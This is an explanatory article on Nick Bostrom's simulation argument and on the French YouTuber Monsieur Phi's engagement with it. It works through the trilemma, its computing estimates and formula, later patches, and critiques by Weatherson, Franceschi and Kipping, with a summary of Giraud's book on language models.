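# Monsieur Phi (Thibaut Giraud) on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument

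## Thibaut Giraud and his work on Bostrom's ideas

Thibaut Giraud is a French philosopher who explains philosophy to a general audience on YouTube as Monsieur Phi. One of his early subjects seems to have been the simulation argument, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published while at Oxford. Outside philosophy, most readers know Bostrom for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

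The argument starts from a guess that our distant descendants could have enormous computing power and use some of it to simulate their ancestors, in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. If they did this many times, most people with experiences like ours would live in simulations. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) presents a trilemma, concluding that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization survives to technological maturity, almost none that does runs many simulations of its ancestors, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. He doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation.

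### The argument and the hypothesis

The *simulation argument* is the reasoning that leads to the trilemma. The *simulation hypothesis*, the claim that we live in a computer simulation, is only one of the trilemma's three options. A person can therefore accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. For example, someone who expects humanity to destroy itself within a few centuries, and thinks that other civilizations do the same, can agree with Bostrom's reasoning and still believe that we don't live in a simulation.

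Bostrom has taken this kind of position himself. The Brazilian film scholar Suppía (2021) reports in *O argumento da simulação e seu caldo de cultura* that Bostrom says he believes the argument but not the hypothesis. Suppía finds this a little contradictory, since the argument contains the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is only one of three possibilities joined by "or" in the argument, so someone can accept the argument without believing the hypothesis.

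Suppía also writes that only one of the three options is true, whereas Bostrom wrote "at least one". Two could be true together if most civilizations died young and the few survivors had no interest in simulating their ancestors. On Suppía's reading, proof that humanity is about to go extinct would also prove that we don't live in a simulation, while on Bostrom's it would leave that question open.

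The same confusion appears in better-informed sources. According to the summary of *Simulation totale* (2024), an article in the French popular-science monthly Pour la science, Bostrom judged it probable twenty years ago that our reality is a simulation. The astronomer David Kipping, whom Suppía cites, complains that the media often present the hypothesis as very likely, which makes sense only if one has already ruled out the other two options. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) addresses what the argument is in the first question and whether he really believes that we are in a computer simulation in the second.

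### The channel and its 2016 episode

Giraud taught philosophy before he made videos about it. In his own description of the channel, reproduced in *Monsieur Phi* (2018) on TheTVDB, an online database of series, he says he is a philosophy teacher who made videos at night and, having taken leave from teaching, now makes them by day too. The channel began on 3 August 2016. By mid-April 2018, TheTVDB listed 66 episodes averaging 12 minutes each, or about three episodes a month.

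Hutin (2018) included Monsieur Phi in *Les chaînes YouTube culturelles et scientifiques francophones*, an inventory of more than 350 French-language channels that teachers might use, compiled with support from the Ministry of Culture. She says that a listing is not an endorsement, though she tried to leave out channels with hollow or anti-scientific content. Dated audience figures for Giraud are lacking, but Hutin's foreword names a handful of the most-followed channels of late 2018, and his isn't one of them.

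The only evidence the search found for an episode on the simulation argument is a footnote by Suppía. He writes that after Elon Musk defended the simulation hypothesis at the 2016 Code Conference, many YouTubers and science popularizers repeated it. He cites two videos as examples, one of them from 2016 by "M. Phi". Given the name and the year, this is very probably Giraud. If so, the video came out in the channel's first five months. The search found no title, exact date, running time, format or list of sources for it, and nothing about what Giraud concludes.

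Suppía's remark that such videos "repeated" the hypothesis does not establish that they endorsed it. He does not distinguish the argument from the hypothesis, so he could have written the same footnote about a video that carefully explained the trilemma as about one that claimed we live in a computer.

Since July 2017, Giraud has also presented *Axiome*, a podcast on mathematics and philosophy, with the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, who runs the channel Science4All. Hoang has written a book that bases a philosophy of knowledge on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The simulation argument would therefore suit *Axiome*, as much of it depends on how confident a person should be about their own place in the world. Rephonic lists 31 episodes of the podcast. The latest four are about a science-fiction story that Hoang wrote with a fellow YouTuber, other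 people's videos on pseudoscience and on climate reports, the Covid lockdown, and the thermodynamics of life. None of the four descriptions mentions simulation, but one of the other 27 episodes may discuss it.

### Superintelligence, and who brought Bostrom to France

Giraud is linked more clearly to Bostrom's work on superintelligence than to his simulation argument. Giraud has posted a talk online called "Conférence sur la super-intelligence + suppléments" (a lecture on superintelligence, with extras). Hoang lists it, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and TEDxOxford talk on the end of humanity, among the references for an episode of Science4All, BetaSeries' *De l'IA à la superintelligence*. The episode deals with "AI takeoff", the idea that a machine below human level might turn into a superintelligence quickly and with little warning, and Hoang's description compares this to a time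 bomb.

So Giraud's talk is on a subject Bostrom has written about, but BetaSeries gives only the title, and we can't tell from it which of Bostrom's claims he explains or whether he agrees with them. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the book as being about where artificial intelligence and related technologies may lead, and how they could endanger civilization. None of this depends on the simulation argument. A reader can believe that superintelligent machines are dangerous and think the trilemma a waste of time, or the reverse, so we can infer little about Giraud's view of the simulation argument from his interest in superintelligence.

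Giraud was not the first to introduce this reasoning to France. Bostrom had written a first version of the simulation paper by May 2001 and published it in 2003. The philosopher Paul Franceschi published an academic paper on it in French in 2016, the year Giraud's channel began. *Superintelligence* also reached French readers independently of Giraud, through a French edition from Dunod that carries a line from *Le Monde* about Bostrom's search for technical means to avoid the worst.

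French readers could also find a refutation of the simulation argument on the personal website of Fabien Besnard, a mathematician at the engineering school EPF. Suppía quotes it at length. Besnard's objection is partly about probability. We can calculate the chance of throwing a double with two dice because we know all the ways they can land, but nobody has such a list for the civilizations that might exist. This is a strong objection to the claim that we are 99 per cent likely to be simulated. I'm less sure it applies to the trilemma, which doesn't assign probabilities to its options.

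 It says only that they can't all be false.

Giraud probably played a more modest role, as one of the early people to discuss Bostrom's argument on French-language YouTube, in the months after Musk made it a popular topic.

### *La Parole aux machines*

In 2025 Giraud published *La Parole aux machines* (roughly, "the machines have the floor"), a 480-page book on the philosophy of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. *Robots parleurs*, Anselin's May 2026 review in the online journal *La Vie des idées*, goes through the book's main arguments and does not mention Bostrom.

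In much of the book, Giraud argues against the phrase "stochastic parrot", which critics use for a program that strings together fragments of text by probability. He grants that a language model calculates, at each step, how likely each next word is, but he objects that the phrase leaves out what the model builds internally in order to predict well. He points to a model trained only on written records of chess games. Some of its artificial neurons (small units of calculation) become more or less active depending on whether a piece stands on a particular square. When researchers forced those neurons to a different value, the model's next moves changed as their interpretation predicted, in a way that fitted a board without the piece. This is good evidence that the model uses this internal state to choose its moves, because a mere correlation between neurons and squares might have played no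 part in them.

Giraud also argues that it is very hard to show that a model *can't* do something. Users discover an ability when they find a prompt that brings it out, and the possible prompts are practically endless, so repeated failures are weak evidence that the ability is missing. He directs this argument at particular commentators, including the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven. A man who graded an AI's philosophy paper in a test with Enthoven recalls on Alexandre Gilbert's blog that Enthoven concluded AI could never do it. Giraud then analysed the test in a dialogue and, by the grader's account, showed that AI can frame better philosophical problems than some teachers or students.

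Functionalism underlies all this. It is the theory that beliefs and desires are defined by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of. On this view, a computer with the same functional organization as a brain could in principle have comparable mental states. Giraud defends the view against John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle wanted to show that a machine could talk without understanding. Giraud replies that the man is only one part of the system, and that if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole room, including the man and the rule book. He also asks whether language models have structural features like those in some neuroscientific models of consciousness.

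Anselin admires how the book teaches but has doubts about some of its vocabulary. Giraud distinguishes autonomy of means (planning how to reach a goal), of ends (choosing the goal) and of values (changing one's principles), and suggests that language models have some degree of each. Yet he also calls them simulators and not agents, meaning programs that respond to an input with no intentions of their own. (This sense of "simulator" is unrelated to Bostrom's simulations of past civilizations.) Given that description, Anselin thinks talk of autonomous values goes too far, and that it would be safer to describe a complex statistical system whose results are unpredictable when conditions change. Anselin would also qualify the opening thesis. Machines now rival us if speaking means producing coherent text in conversation, but the answer is less clear if speaking takes intention, lived experience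 and a place in social practices.

Giraud's functionalism bears on Bostrom's argument, though Anselin doesn't make the connection. The simulation argument requires simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom bases this on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain if the right computations take place. A functionalist has little reason to reject that premise. Giraud could accept it without taking a position on the trilemma, since minds might be possible on computers that no civilization ever builds or wants to use for such simulations. Anselin regrets, though, that Giraud doesn't take on more radical opponents such as the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who insists that cognition is rooted in a living body. If Bitbol is right, and consciousness needs such a body too, even a perfect simulation of the past would contain no conscious people, and Bostrom's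 argument would fail however many simulations were run.

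## From computing power to three options

Bostrom's argument requires simulated people to be conscious, but its premise about consciousness is weaker than the functionalism that Anselin describes in Giraud's book. Bostrom assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other). He doesn't assume that a machine has a mind just because it behaves like a person, even in conversation. So a reader could reject Giraud's reply to the Chinese room, where the rule book doesn't copy a brain, and still accept Bostrom's premise.

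Brains also depend on chemicals smaller than a synapse, such as neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors. Bostrom accepts that these matter for thought and learning, but holds that they affect experience only by changing what the brain computes. If two brains could never differ in experience without some difference in how their synapses fire, then a simulation that reproduced the firing would also reproduce the experience.

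Bostrom takes this premise as given and refers readers to the literature for arguments. If it is false, as Bitbol's view implies, every civilization could mature and run millions of simulations without creating anyone conscious, in which case all three options would be false. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in the premise should therefore leave a 20 per cent chance that the argument gives no support to the trilemma, however good the rest of it is.

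### The cost of a human history

Bostrom reports two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because researchers understood how it enhances contrast well enough to reproduce that function on a computer. Scaling up from the retinal tissue to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second (a one followed by 14 zeros). Bostrom's own earlier estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The requirement could be higher if a simulation had to include the inner workings of synapses. He also expects efficiency gains, since brains probably use many noisy parts to do work that fewer reliable ones could do. Sensory input adds almost nothing, at most about 10⁸ bits per second.

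To cover all of human history, he multiplies these figures by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds per year. He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. This seems to be a slip, as the product is about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, more than ten times as much.

The other side of the comparison is how fast a computer could run. The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler outlined a machine the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Robert Bradbury, in an unpublished manuscript, roughly estimated 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Matching that would take about 10²¹ of Drexler's cubes, which would fill a millionth of Earth's volume. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a far higher theoretical limit, 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a single kilogram of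 matter, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it because nobody knows how to design a machine that comes close.

Dividing 10³⁶ by 10⁴² gives one millionth, so on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer could run the entire mental history of humankind by using a millionth of its power, or less, for one second. Correcting the slip raises the top of the range to 15 millionths, which makes no difference to the argument. Even if simulating the brains or their surroundings multiplied the computation needed by 100,000, the machine would finish one history in about a second and a half at full power. Without that extra computation, a machine that devoted only a millionth of its capacity to simulations would complete a million of them in about six months.

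The argument does not depend on when a posthuman civilization might arise. Bostrom says it works equally well for someone who thinks such a civilization is hundreds of thousands of years away.

### Leaving most of the universe out

A simulation needs a world as well as brains. Bostrom accepts that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level would take too much computing power without radically new physics, but he argues that simulators need to compute only enough to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a highly compressed form, since people see only a few of their properties. They can fill in what an electron microscope shows when someone looks.

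Computers are an exception, because people build them to exploit microscopic processes and then check the results independently. Bostrom says a simulation might have to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements. In 2003 he thought this would take little computing power, though he added in a footnote that simulating our machines might one day take more than simulating our brains.

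He also imagines a director with enough computing power to keep track of what everyone believes. The director would see that someone was about to make an observation and add the necessary detail. If something still went wrong, the director could edit the memories of the people who noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene.

Bostrom gives no figure for any of this and only judges it plausible that simulating brains would take most of the computing power. Keeping billions of people's observations consistent might be harder than it sounds. The best support for his view is the large margin in the earlier estimates.

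In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom compares the method to computer games, which typically draw only what the player can see and sometimes generate the landscape as the player moves. He expects superintelligent AI to perfect such techniques, and points out that the human brain already produces dreams that convince the dreamer. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom says this critique is one of several that miss the point because they assume a fully detailed universe. He adds that even if someone could simulate a universe completely, the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified simulations, so we would still be unlikely to live in a complete one.

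He answers a result from quantum physics in a similar way. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin tried to show that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some media reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers. They could also skip simulating the physics and produce only the instrument readings that physicists expect.

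Simulations within simulations are a more serious problem, because if simulated people build powerful computers and run ancestor simulations of their own, the original machine has to do the computing for all of them. Bostrom answers that the simulators could limit how much computing a simulated civilization does, or end the simulation when it starts to use too much. Most civilizations would then be simulated ones that never get to simulate anyone else.

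### Counting simulated people

To turn all this into an argument, Bostrom counts people. Consider all the real (unsimulated) civilizations that reach about our level of technology, and define:

- f_P: the fraction of them that survive to become posthuman
- f_I: the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that include some individuals with both the interest and the resources to run a significant number
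- N_I: the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs
- H: the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman

For each real civilization, there are on average H real people at the pre-posthuman stage. There are also f_P × f_I × N_I simulated histories, and Bostrom assumes that each of these contains H people too. The simulated fraction is the number of simulated people divided by the total:

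f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I × H) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × H + H)

H appears in every term, so it cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The value of f_sim depends on the number of simulated histories per real one. If 1 per cent of civilizations mature, 1 per cent of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million, there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every real one, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. With ten thousand simulations each, the ratio is one to one and f_sim is 0.5. With a thousand each, there is one simulated history for every ten real ones, and f_sim falls to about 0.09.

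The trilemma follows because Bostrom takes N_I to be enormous. If N_I is a million, f_sim is below 99 per cent only if f_P × f_I is less than about one in 10,000, so at least one of the two fractions must be under 1 per cent. If N_I is a trillion, at least one must be under about one in 100,000. So either almost no civilization matures, or almost no mature civilization is interested, or f_sim is close to one.

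The argument depends heavily on the computing estimates. Bostrom calls that part of his 2003 paper "not philosophically necessary", but this understates its importance, because the three options don't follow without some reason to think that N_I is huge. He is more accurate in his FAQ, where he says that the argument relies crucially on empirical premises about future technology.

The argument also moves from what civilizations *could* do to what they *would* do. If a tenth of civilizations mature, a tenth of those are interested in running simulations, and each of these runs only ten, then f_sim is only 9 per cent, even though neither fraction is close to zero. Bostrom can deal with this case by wording the option about mature civilizations carefully. In the abstract of the 2003 paper, he words it as the claim that posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run a *significant number*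 of simulations, which covers those that run a few as well as those that run none.

The formula also requires the number of people to be finite. In an infinite universe, there could be infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many real ones, and the fraction would be undefined. Bostrom suggests using densities instead. We would draw a sphere at the bottom level of reality, centered on the computer running our simulation (if there is one), and measure the fraction of observations inside the sphere that come from simulations. The value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit would replace f_sim.

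### What would make each option true

Bostrom has worded the option about early failure in two ways. In the 2003 abstract, he says that the *human species* is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman. The formula, however, is about civilizations in general, and applying it to humanity requires assuming that humanity is no exception. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, refers instead to almost all civilizations at our level, which is closer to the formula.

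For this option to be true, something has to stop nearly every civilization. Bostrom thinks the most natural explanation is a powerful and dangerous technology that civilizations eventually develop. His example is self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter, like mechanical bacteria. A species could also remain near our level for a very long time before dying out, or its technology could collapse and leave primitive societies that never recover. A single discovery could explain why even 99,999 civilizations in 100,000 fail, if it is both easy to make and almost impossible to survive, because they would all face the same laws of physics.

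Mature civilizations would run almost no simulations only if they converged on avoiding them. They might all conclude that it is wrong to create simulated ancestors who suffer. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral, and each civilization would also need a social structure that could effectively ban what it considered immoral. Alternatively, posthumans might lose the desire to run simulations. They might already know too much to learn anything from simulating the past, and they could get pleasure with far fewer resources by stimulating the reward centres of their brains.

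Even rare exceptions would break this pattern. If a tenth of civilizations mature and each interested one runs a trillion simulations, f_sim stays below 99 per cent only if fewer than about one mature civilization in a billion is interested. A single rich hobbyist could make a civilization count as interested. Bostrom therefore concludes that, on this option, posthuman societies must be very different from ours, with almost no wealthy individuals who have human-like desires and are free to act on them. This is hard to believe if a billion civilizations each decide independently, but easier if technological maturity changes what any mind wants, and nobody knows whether it does.

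If instead almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, the cosmos they see is a small part of what exists. The computer that runs it is in another universe, whose physics may or may not resemble theirs. The simulators may themselves be simulated, and there could be many levels, because one simulated computer can run another, much as a laptop can run a program that imitates a different machine. Bostrom counts only ancestor simulations because he thinks the reasoning is more solid for them than for simulations of beings very unlike their makers.

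### The gap in the formula

Cancelling H was a mistake, as Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), because H stands for two different averages. In the count of real people, it is the average population of all civilizations before the posthuman stage. In the count of simulated people, it should be the average for only those civilizations that run simulations, because they simulate their own histories. If these civilizations matured unusually fast, their histories would contain far fewer people than the average.

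In a small example, one civilization has 999 billion people and dies out without maturing. Another matures after only 1 billion people have lived in it, and then simulates its history a thousand times. The formula gives 500 simulated histories per real one, which makes f_sim 99.8 per cent. But there are 1,000 billion simulated people and 1,000 billion real ones, so the true fraction is 50 per cent. All three options are false in this world, because half of all civilizations mature, every mature one runs many simulations, and half of all people are real.

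Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which they consider sufficient. One is to assume that civilizations which never run many simulations don't have astronomically larger populations, on average, than those that do. In their worked example, the average population of the first group is at most a million times that of the second. Suppose that fewer than 99 per cent of people live in simulations, and that "many" simulations means a trillion or more. Then for every civilization that runs many, there must be at least 9,999 that don't. If 99 or more of those 9,999 matured but did not run many simulations, then at most 1 per cent of mature civilizations run many. If fewer than 99 did, then more than 9,900 never matured, so at least 99 per cent of all civilizations fail to reach maturity.

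The assumption about population looks safe. Roughly 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If that is typical of civilizations that go on to run simulations, those that don't would need to average more than 100 million billion people each for the assumption to fail. A world with a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that number. Bostrom and Kulczycki think this is ample time for a species like ours either to die out or to become posthuman.

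Their other repair uses what we know about our own place in history. They rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor that could run at one megahertz. The person born closest to that moment has a "computer age birth rank" of 1, and the next closest has rank 2. If your rank is one billion, at most one person in any history has your rank, however many people that history contains. A civilization that lasts for 100 million years without running a simulation therefore adds no more people of your rank than one that matures quickly. This lets us compare numbers of histories again, and simulated histories would far outnumber real ones if the other two options were false.

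This works only if we have no other evidence that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki describe what such evidence could look like. Suppose we knew that every civilization that runs simulations starts within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and that it shuts down any simulated civilization that takes more than a few years to do the same. We have had such processors for decades and still can't run ancestor simulations, so we would have reason to think we are not in a simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no such evidence.

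Wehr (2017) found errors in both repairs while trying to write them out in predicate logic, a formal language in which each step of a proof is explicit. He corrected the errors and proved the strongest versions he could, but he considers the results much less impressive than the originals. He also complains that vague words for size make the argument sound better than it is. In the population repair, for example, "almost no civilization matures" is true if at least 99 per cent fail, so in a galaxy with a million civilizations at our level, up to 10,000 could still mature.

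## From the share of simulated people to what we should believe

If almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, it takes a further step to conclude that *you* probably do. Bostrom takes it with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose we know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations. Suppose also that we have no information that makes our own experiences more or less likely than other people's to come from a computer. Then our credence that we live in a simulation should be x:

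Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence, which is how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. SIM is the claim that one lives in a simulation, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Bostrom compares this to a case in which 30 per cent of people carry a certain sequence in a part of their DNA with no known function. The sequence has no visible effects and no known link to any trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be 30 per cent confident that you carry it. Carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, but only because everyone's experiences differ, so this doesn't help you work out which group you are in.

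The example matters because the principle is easy to accept for minds that are identical in every detail, and we have no reason to think simulated people are exact copies of us. Your particular memories and bookshelf don't show that you are real, because every person, real or simulated, has details that nobody else shares. Those details would be useful evidence only if you had some reason to expect them more often in real lives than in simulated ones.

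The gene case is easier in one respect, because laboratories could measure how many people carry the sequence, whereas nobody can measure f_sim. A person has to average over the possible values of f_sim, weighting each by how likely it seems. Someone who thinks there is a one-third chance that almost everyone is simulated, and a two-thirds chance that almost nobody is, should be about one-third confident of living in a simulation.

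Bostrom adds two supporting arguments. In the first, almost everyone lives in a simulation, and everyone has to bet on whether they do. If they all bet that they do, almost all of them win. This is less persuasive to someone who doubts the principle, because it depends on how many people win, and the few real people who follow the same policy lose. In the second, the simulated share rises from 98 per cent to 99, 99.9 and 99.9999. At 100 per cent you could deduce that you were simulated, so it seems reasonable for your confidence to approach certainty as the share approaches 100 per cent.

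In 2019, the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on whether we could be early, with all the simulated people still to come. Bostrom replied that we could, but that nobody, real or simulated, can tell which generation they belong to. If they all guess that they come before the simulations, almost all of them are wrong.

### How weak the principle is

Indifference principles have a bad reputation in philosophy because many of them give contradictory answers. Suppose you know only that a cube's sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 1 centimetre is one-half. If you treat all volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres as equally likely, the chance is one-eighth. Bostrom avoids this problem, known as Bertrand's paradox, by limiting his principle to the question of which person you are, given how many people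 there are of each kind. The principle doesn't require treating rival theories about the world as equally likely.

He also distinguishes the principle from the premise of the Doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of human births makes humanity more likely to end soon than we had thought. That argument requires us to reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who will ever live, even though we know we live in the early twenty-first century. Bostrom's principle applies only when we don't know which group we belong to, so a person can accept it and still reject the Doomsday argument.

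The philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the principle anyway, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). He distinguishes four readings of it and argues that none supports Bostrom's conclusion. He relies partly on externalism about evidence, the view that a person's evidence depends partly on the world outside their mind. A real woman looking at a tree sees a tree, while a simulated woman with the same experience only seems to see one. On this view the two have different evidence, even though neither can tell from her experience alone which she has. The real woman therefore has information that counts against her being simulated, and Bostrom's principle doesn't apply to her.

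In his FAQ, Bostrom cites a reply he published in 2005 for the difference between his argument and the old puzzle of how you know that you aren't a brain in a vat. The sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up, whereas Bostrom starts by granting that the world is as we think it is, and that we may be justified in being confident of this. He then argues that what we know about technology gives us specific reasons to revise our beliefs. If an infinite universe contained a few brains in vats, we would have no serious reason to worry about being one of them, because they would be so rare, but simulated people might be the majority.

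A determined externalist can still hold that seeing the tree outweighs all of this. But that position would be uncomfortable if reliable records showed that 999 in every 1,000 people who seem to see a tree live in simulations. If all 1,000 reasoned that they see a tree and are therefore real, 999 would be wrong. It is hard to believe that the one real person should ignore the records.

Even if Weatherson is right, part of the trilemma still holds. Bostrom doesn't need an indifference principle to get from his formula to the claim that either f_sim is close to one or one of the other two options is true. He needs it only for the wording in his 2003 abstract, where the last option is that *we* are almost certainly living in a simulation.

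### Franceschi and the choice of reference class

A reference class is the group you count yourself in when you reason about your own place. Franceschi (2016), in *L’argument de la Simulation et le problème de la classe de référence*, argues that Bostrom chose his arbitrarily and that other choices lead to reassuring conclusions. He wants to explain away a result he finds paradoxical. Before hearing the argument, most of us would put the probability that we live in a simulation at or very near zero. Afterwards, if we treat the three options as equally likely, it is about one-third.

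He separates three claims that Bostrom doesn't distinguish: that simulated people will greatly outnumber real ones, that we are probably among them, and that we are therefore deceived about what we are. Bostrom has in mind simulated people who believe they are real, but Franceschi asks us to consider equally sophisticated ones who know they are simulated. These might be the more common kind, because posthumans could think it wrong to deceive the people they create, and because very intelligent simulated people might discover the truth themselves. However many of them there were, we would have no cause for alarm, since we don't believe we are simulated and so can't be among them.

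This is a good point about Bostrom's principle, because if people who know they are simulated count towards f_sim, the fraction could be close to one while we were almost certainly real. We would have information about which group we were in. But counting these people doesn't reduce the number who are deceived, meaning simulated people who think they are real. Suppose there are a billion real people, a trillion deceived people, and a quadrillion who know they are simulated. We can rule out being in the quadrillion, but 99.9 per cent of the rest are simulated. Franceschi concedes in a footnote that a very large number of deceived people is enough to bring back the disturbing conclusion.

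His reassurance therefore depends on posthumans creating few such people. This assumption looks like a version of Bostrom's option that mature civilizations run almost no ancestor simulations, because a medieval village whose inhabitants all knew they were in a computer would be a poor simulation of the Middle Ages.

Franceschi offers two more reference classes. One consists of people in imperfect simulations, whose scientists might need ten years of research to discover that their world was artificial. Such simulations would need less computing power, so there might be more of them, and he says we clearly know that we aren't in one. It's not obvious how we know this, since for the first nine years of that research the people inside would be in the same position as we are.

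The other class comes from virtual reality, which therapists already use to treat phobias. Future people might immerse themselves in a simulated personality, or in an earlier period of their own lives, and believe it was real while it lasted. Franceschi finds this reassuring too, because they would know who they were before and after. During the immersion, though, they would believe what we believe now. If people spent far more hours immersed than not, someone who took this class seriously would have a new reason for doubt.

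Franceschi denies that his variations simply change the problem. He says they keep the structure of the argument, and he quotes Bostrom's 2005 remark that the structure doesn't depend on what kind of beings an advanced civilization creates. He is right about the structure, but the variations change whether we might be in the position of the people in question, and the indifference principle already requires that we might be.

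### Can a simulated person trust the evidence?

Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on physics, which physicists learned by observing the world. If that world is a simulation, their observations may reveal nothing about the reality that contains the computer. The argument would then seem to undermine itself, since the more it persuades us that we are simulated, the less reason we have to believe its premises. The mathematician Fabien Besnard made a version of this objection in 2004.

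Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computing is sound, and the argument works as before. If we are in one, the underlying reality allows simulations, and the option that we live in a simulation is true. Either way, at least one of the three options is true.

This works if the last option is a claim about us, but not if it is that almost all people like us are simulated. We might live in the only simulation anyone ever runs, in a universe with trillions of real people and physics that makes computing take enormous resources. We would then be simulated even though f_sim was tiny, and many civilizations might mature and want to run simulations but lack the resources. In that case, all three options in the formula would be false.

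So Bostrom's reply supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that either we live in a simulation or one of the three options in the formula is true. This is enough to answer the objection that the argument defeats itself. Someone who is confident they are real and expects our descendants to run vast numbers of ancestor simulations still has a problem, because by their own view, the evidence is good.

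### Dividing credence among the options

In the 2003 paper, as quoted by Franceschi, Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence "roughly evenly" among the three options because we know so little. In the 2025 FAQ, he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a figure, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He thinks there is no very strong evidence for or against any option, so each should get a non-negligible probability. People often tell him they accept the argument and that it is *obvious* which option is true, but they disagree about which one. He considers many of them, if not all, overconfident.

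Evidence about one option changes the probability of the others. Bostrom says that if we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilization, early failure would become more likely and the other two options less likely. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no sign of such a danger, early failure would become less likely and the other two options, including that we are simulated, more likely. Someone who gave each option a probability of one-third, treated them as mutually exclusive, and then ruled out early failure would give each of the other two one-half.

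The astronomer David Kipping tried to calculate the probability with Bayes's theorem. According to Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, he first merged early failure and lack of interest into one hypothesis, because both result in no simulations. The other hypothesis is that simulations exist alongside a base reality. With no evidence either way, he gave each a prior probability (the probability before looking at the evidence) of one-half.

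He then distinguished realities that produce simulations of conscious beings from realities that don't. Ours so far doesn't. If there are no simulations anywhere, we are certain to observe this. If there are simulations, most people would still observe the same thing, because each simulated world has less computing power than the one that runs it, and most end up with too little to simulate anyone. Our observation therefore fits the absence of simulations only slightly better than their existence.

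An invented example shows how this leads to a figure just under 50 per cent. Suppose that, if there are simulations, there are 1,000 realities: one base reality and 999 simulated ones. Of the simulated realities, 900 run no simulations of their own. Counting each reality equally, the chance of finding ourselves in one that runs none is 0.9 on this hypothesis and 1 on the other. The probability that we are simulated is then

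(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

If 999 of the 1,000 ran no simulations, the result would be 0.4997.

If humans created a simulation with conscious people in it, this would rule out the hypothesis that there are no simulations, and we would know that we were in one of the 100 realities that run them. Of these, 99 are simulated, so the probability that we are simulated would rise from 47 to 99 per cent. Kipping told Scientific American that this would be "a very strange celebration of our genius". The increase assumes that simulated realities which run simulations greatly outnumber the base reality. If the simulation we created were the only one, we would not be simulated.

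The result of the calculation is mostly the prior Kipping put in. With a prior of 10 per cent for the existence of simulations, the same example gives about 9 per cent. Kipping thinks Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against an elaborate structure of realities within realities, which would justify a prior below one-half. But his result is a useful answer to Elon Musk, who put the odds that we live in base reality at one in billions.

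Bostrom told Scientific American that the result doesn't conflict with his argument, but he called the even prior "rather shaky" because one could just as well give a third to each of his original options, or divide the possibilities some other way and get any answer one liked. This is the same problem as with the cube. His own principle avoids it because it involves only counting people. But his 2003 advice to divide credence roughly evenly is open to the same criticism. His 2025 position is easier to defend, though it offers less guidance.

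### More detailed formulas

Delahaye (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Lille, describes a more ambitious calculation in the Pour la science article *Simulation totale*. Alexandre Bibeau-Delisle and Gilles Brassard, of the University of Montreal, published it in 2021. Brassard is one of the inventors of quantum cryptography. He and Bibeau-Delisle assume that only quantum computers could simulate quantum phenomena efficiently.

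They begin with a formula that supports Bostrom. They take Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit of about 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a brain of 1.4 kilograms that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a civilization that devotes to simulated brains a billionth of the mass of its real ones. For each real brain it could then run

(10⁵⁰ × 1.4) / (10⁹ × 10¹⁶) = 1.4 × 10²⁵ simulated brains

This puts the simulated share extremely close to one. It also relies on Lloyd's limit, which Bostrom chose not to use.

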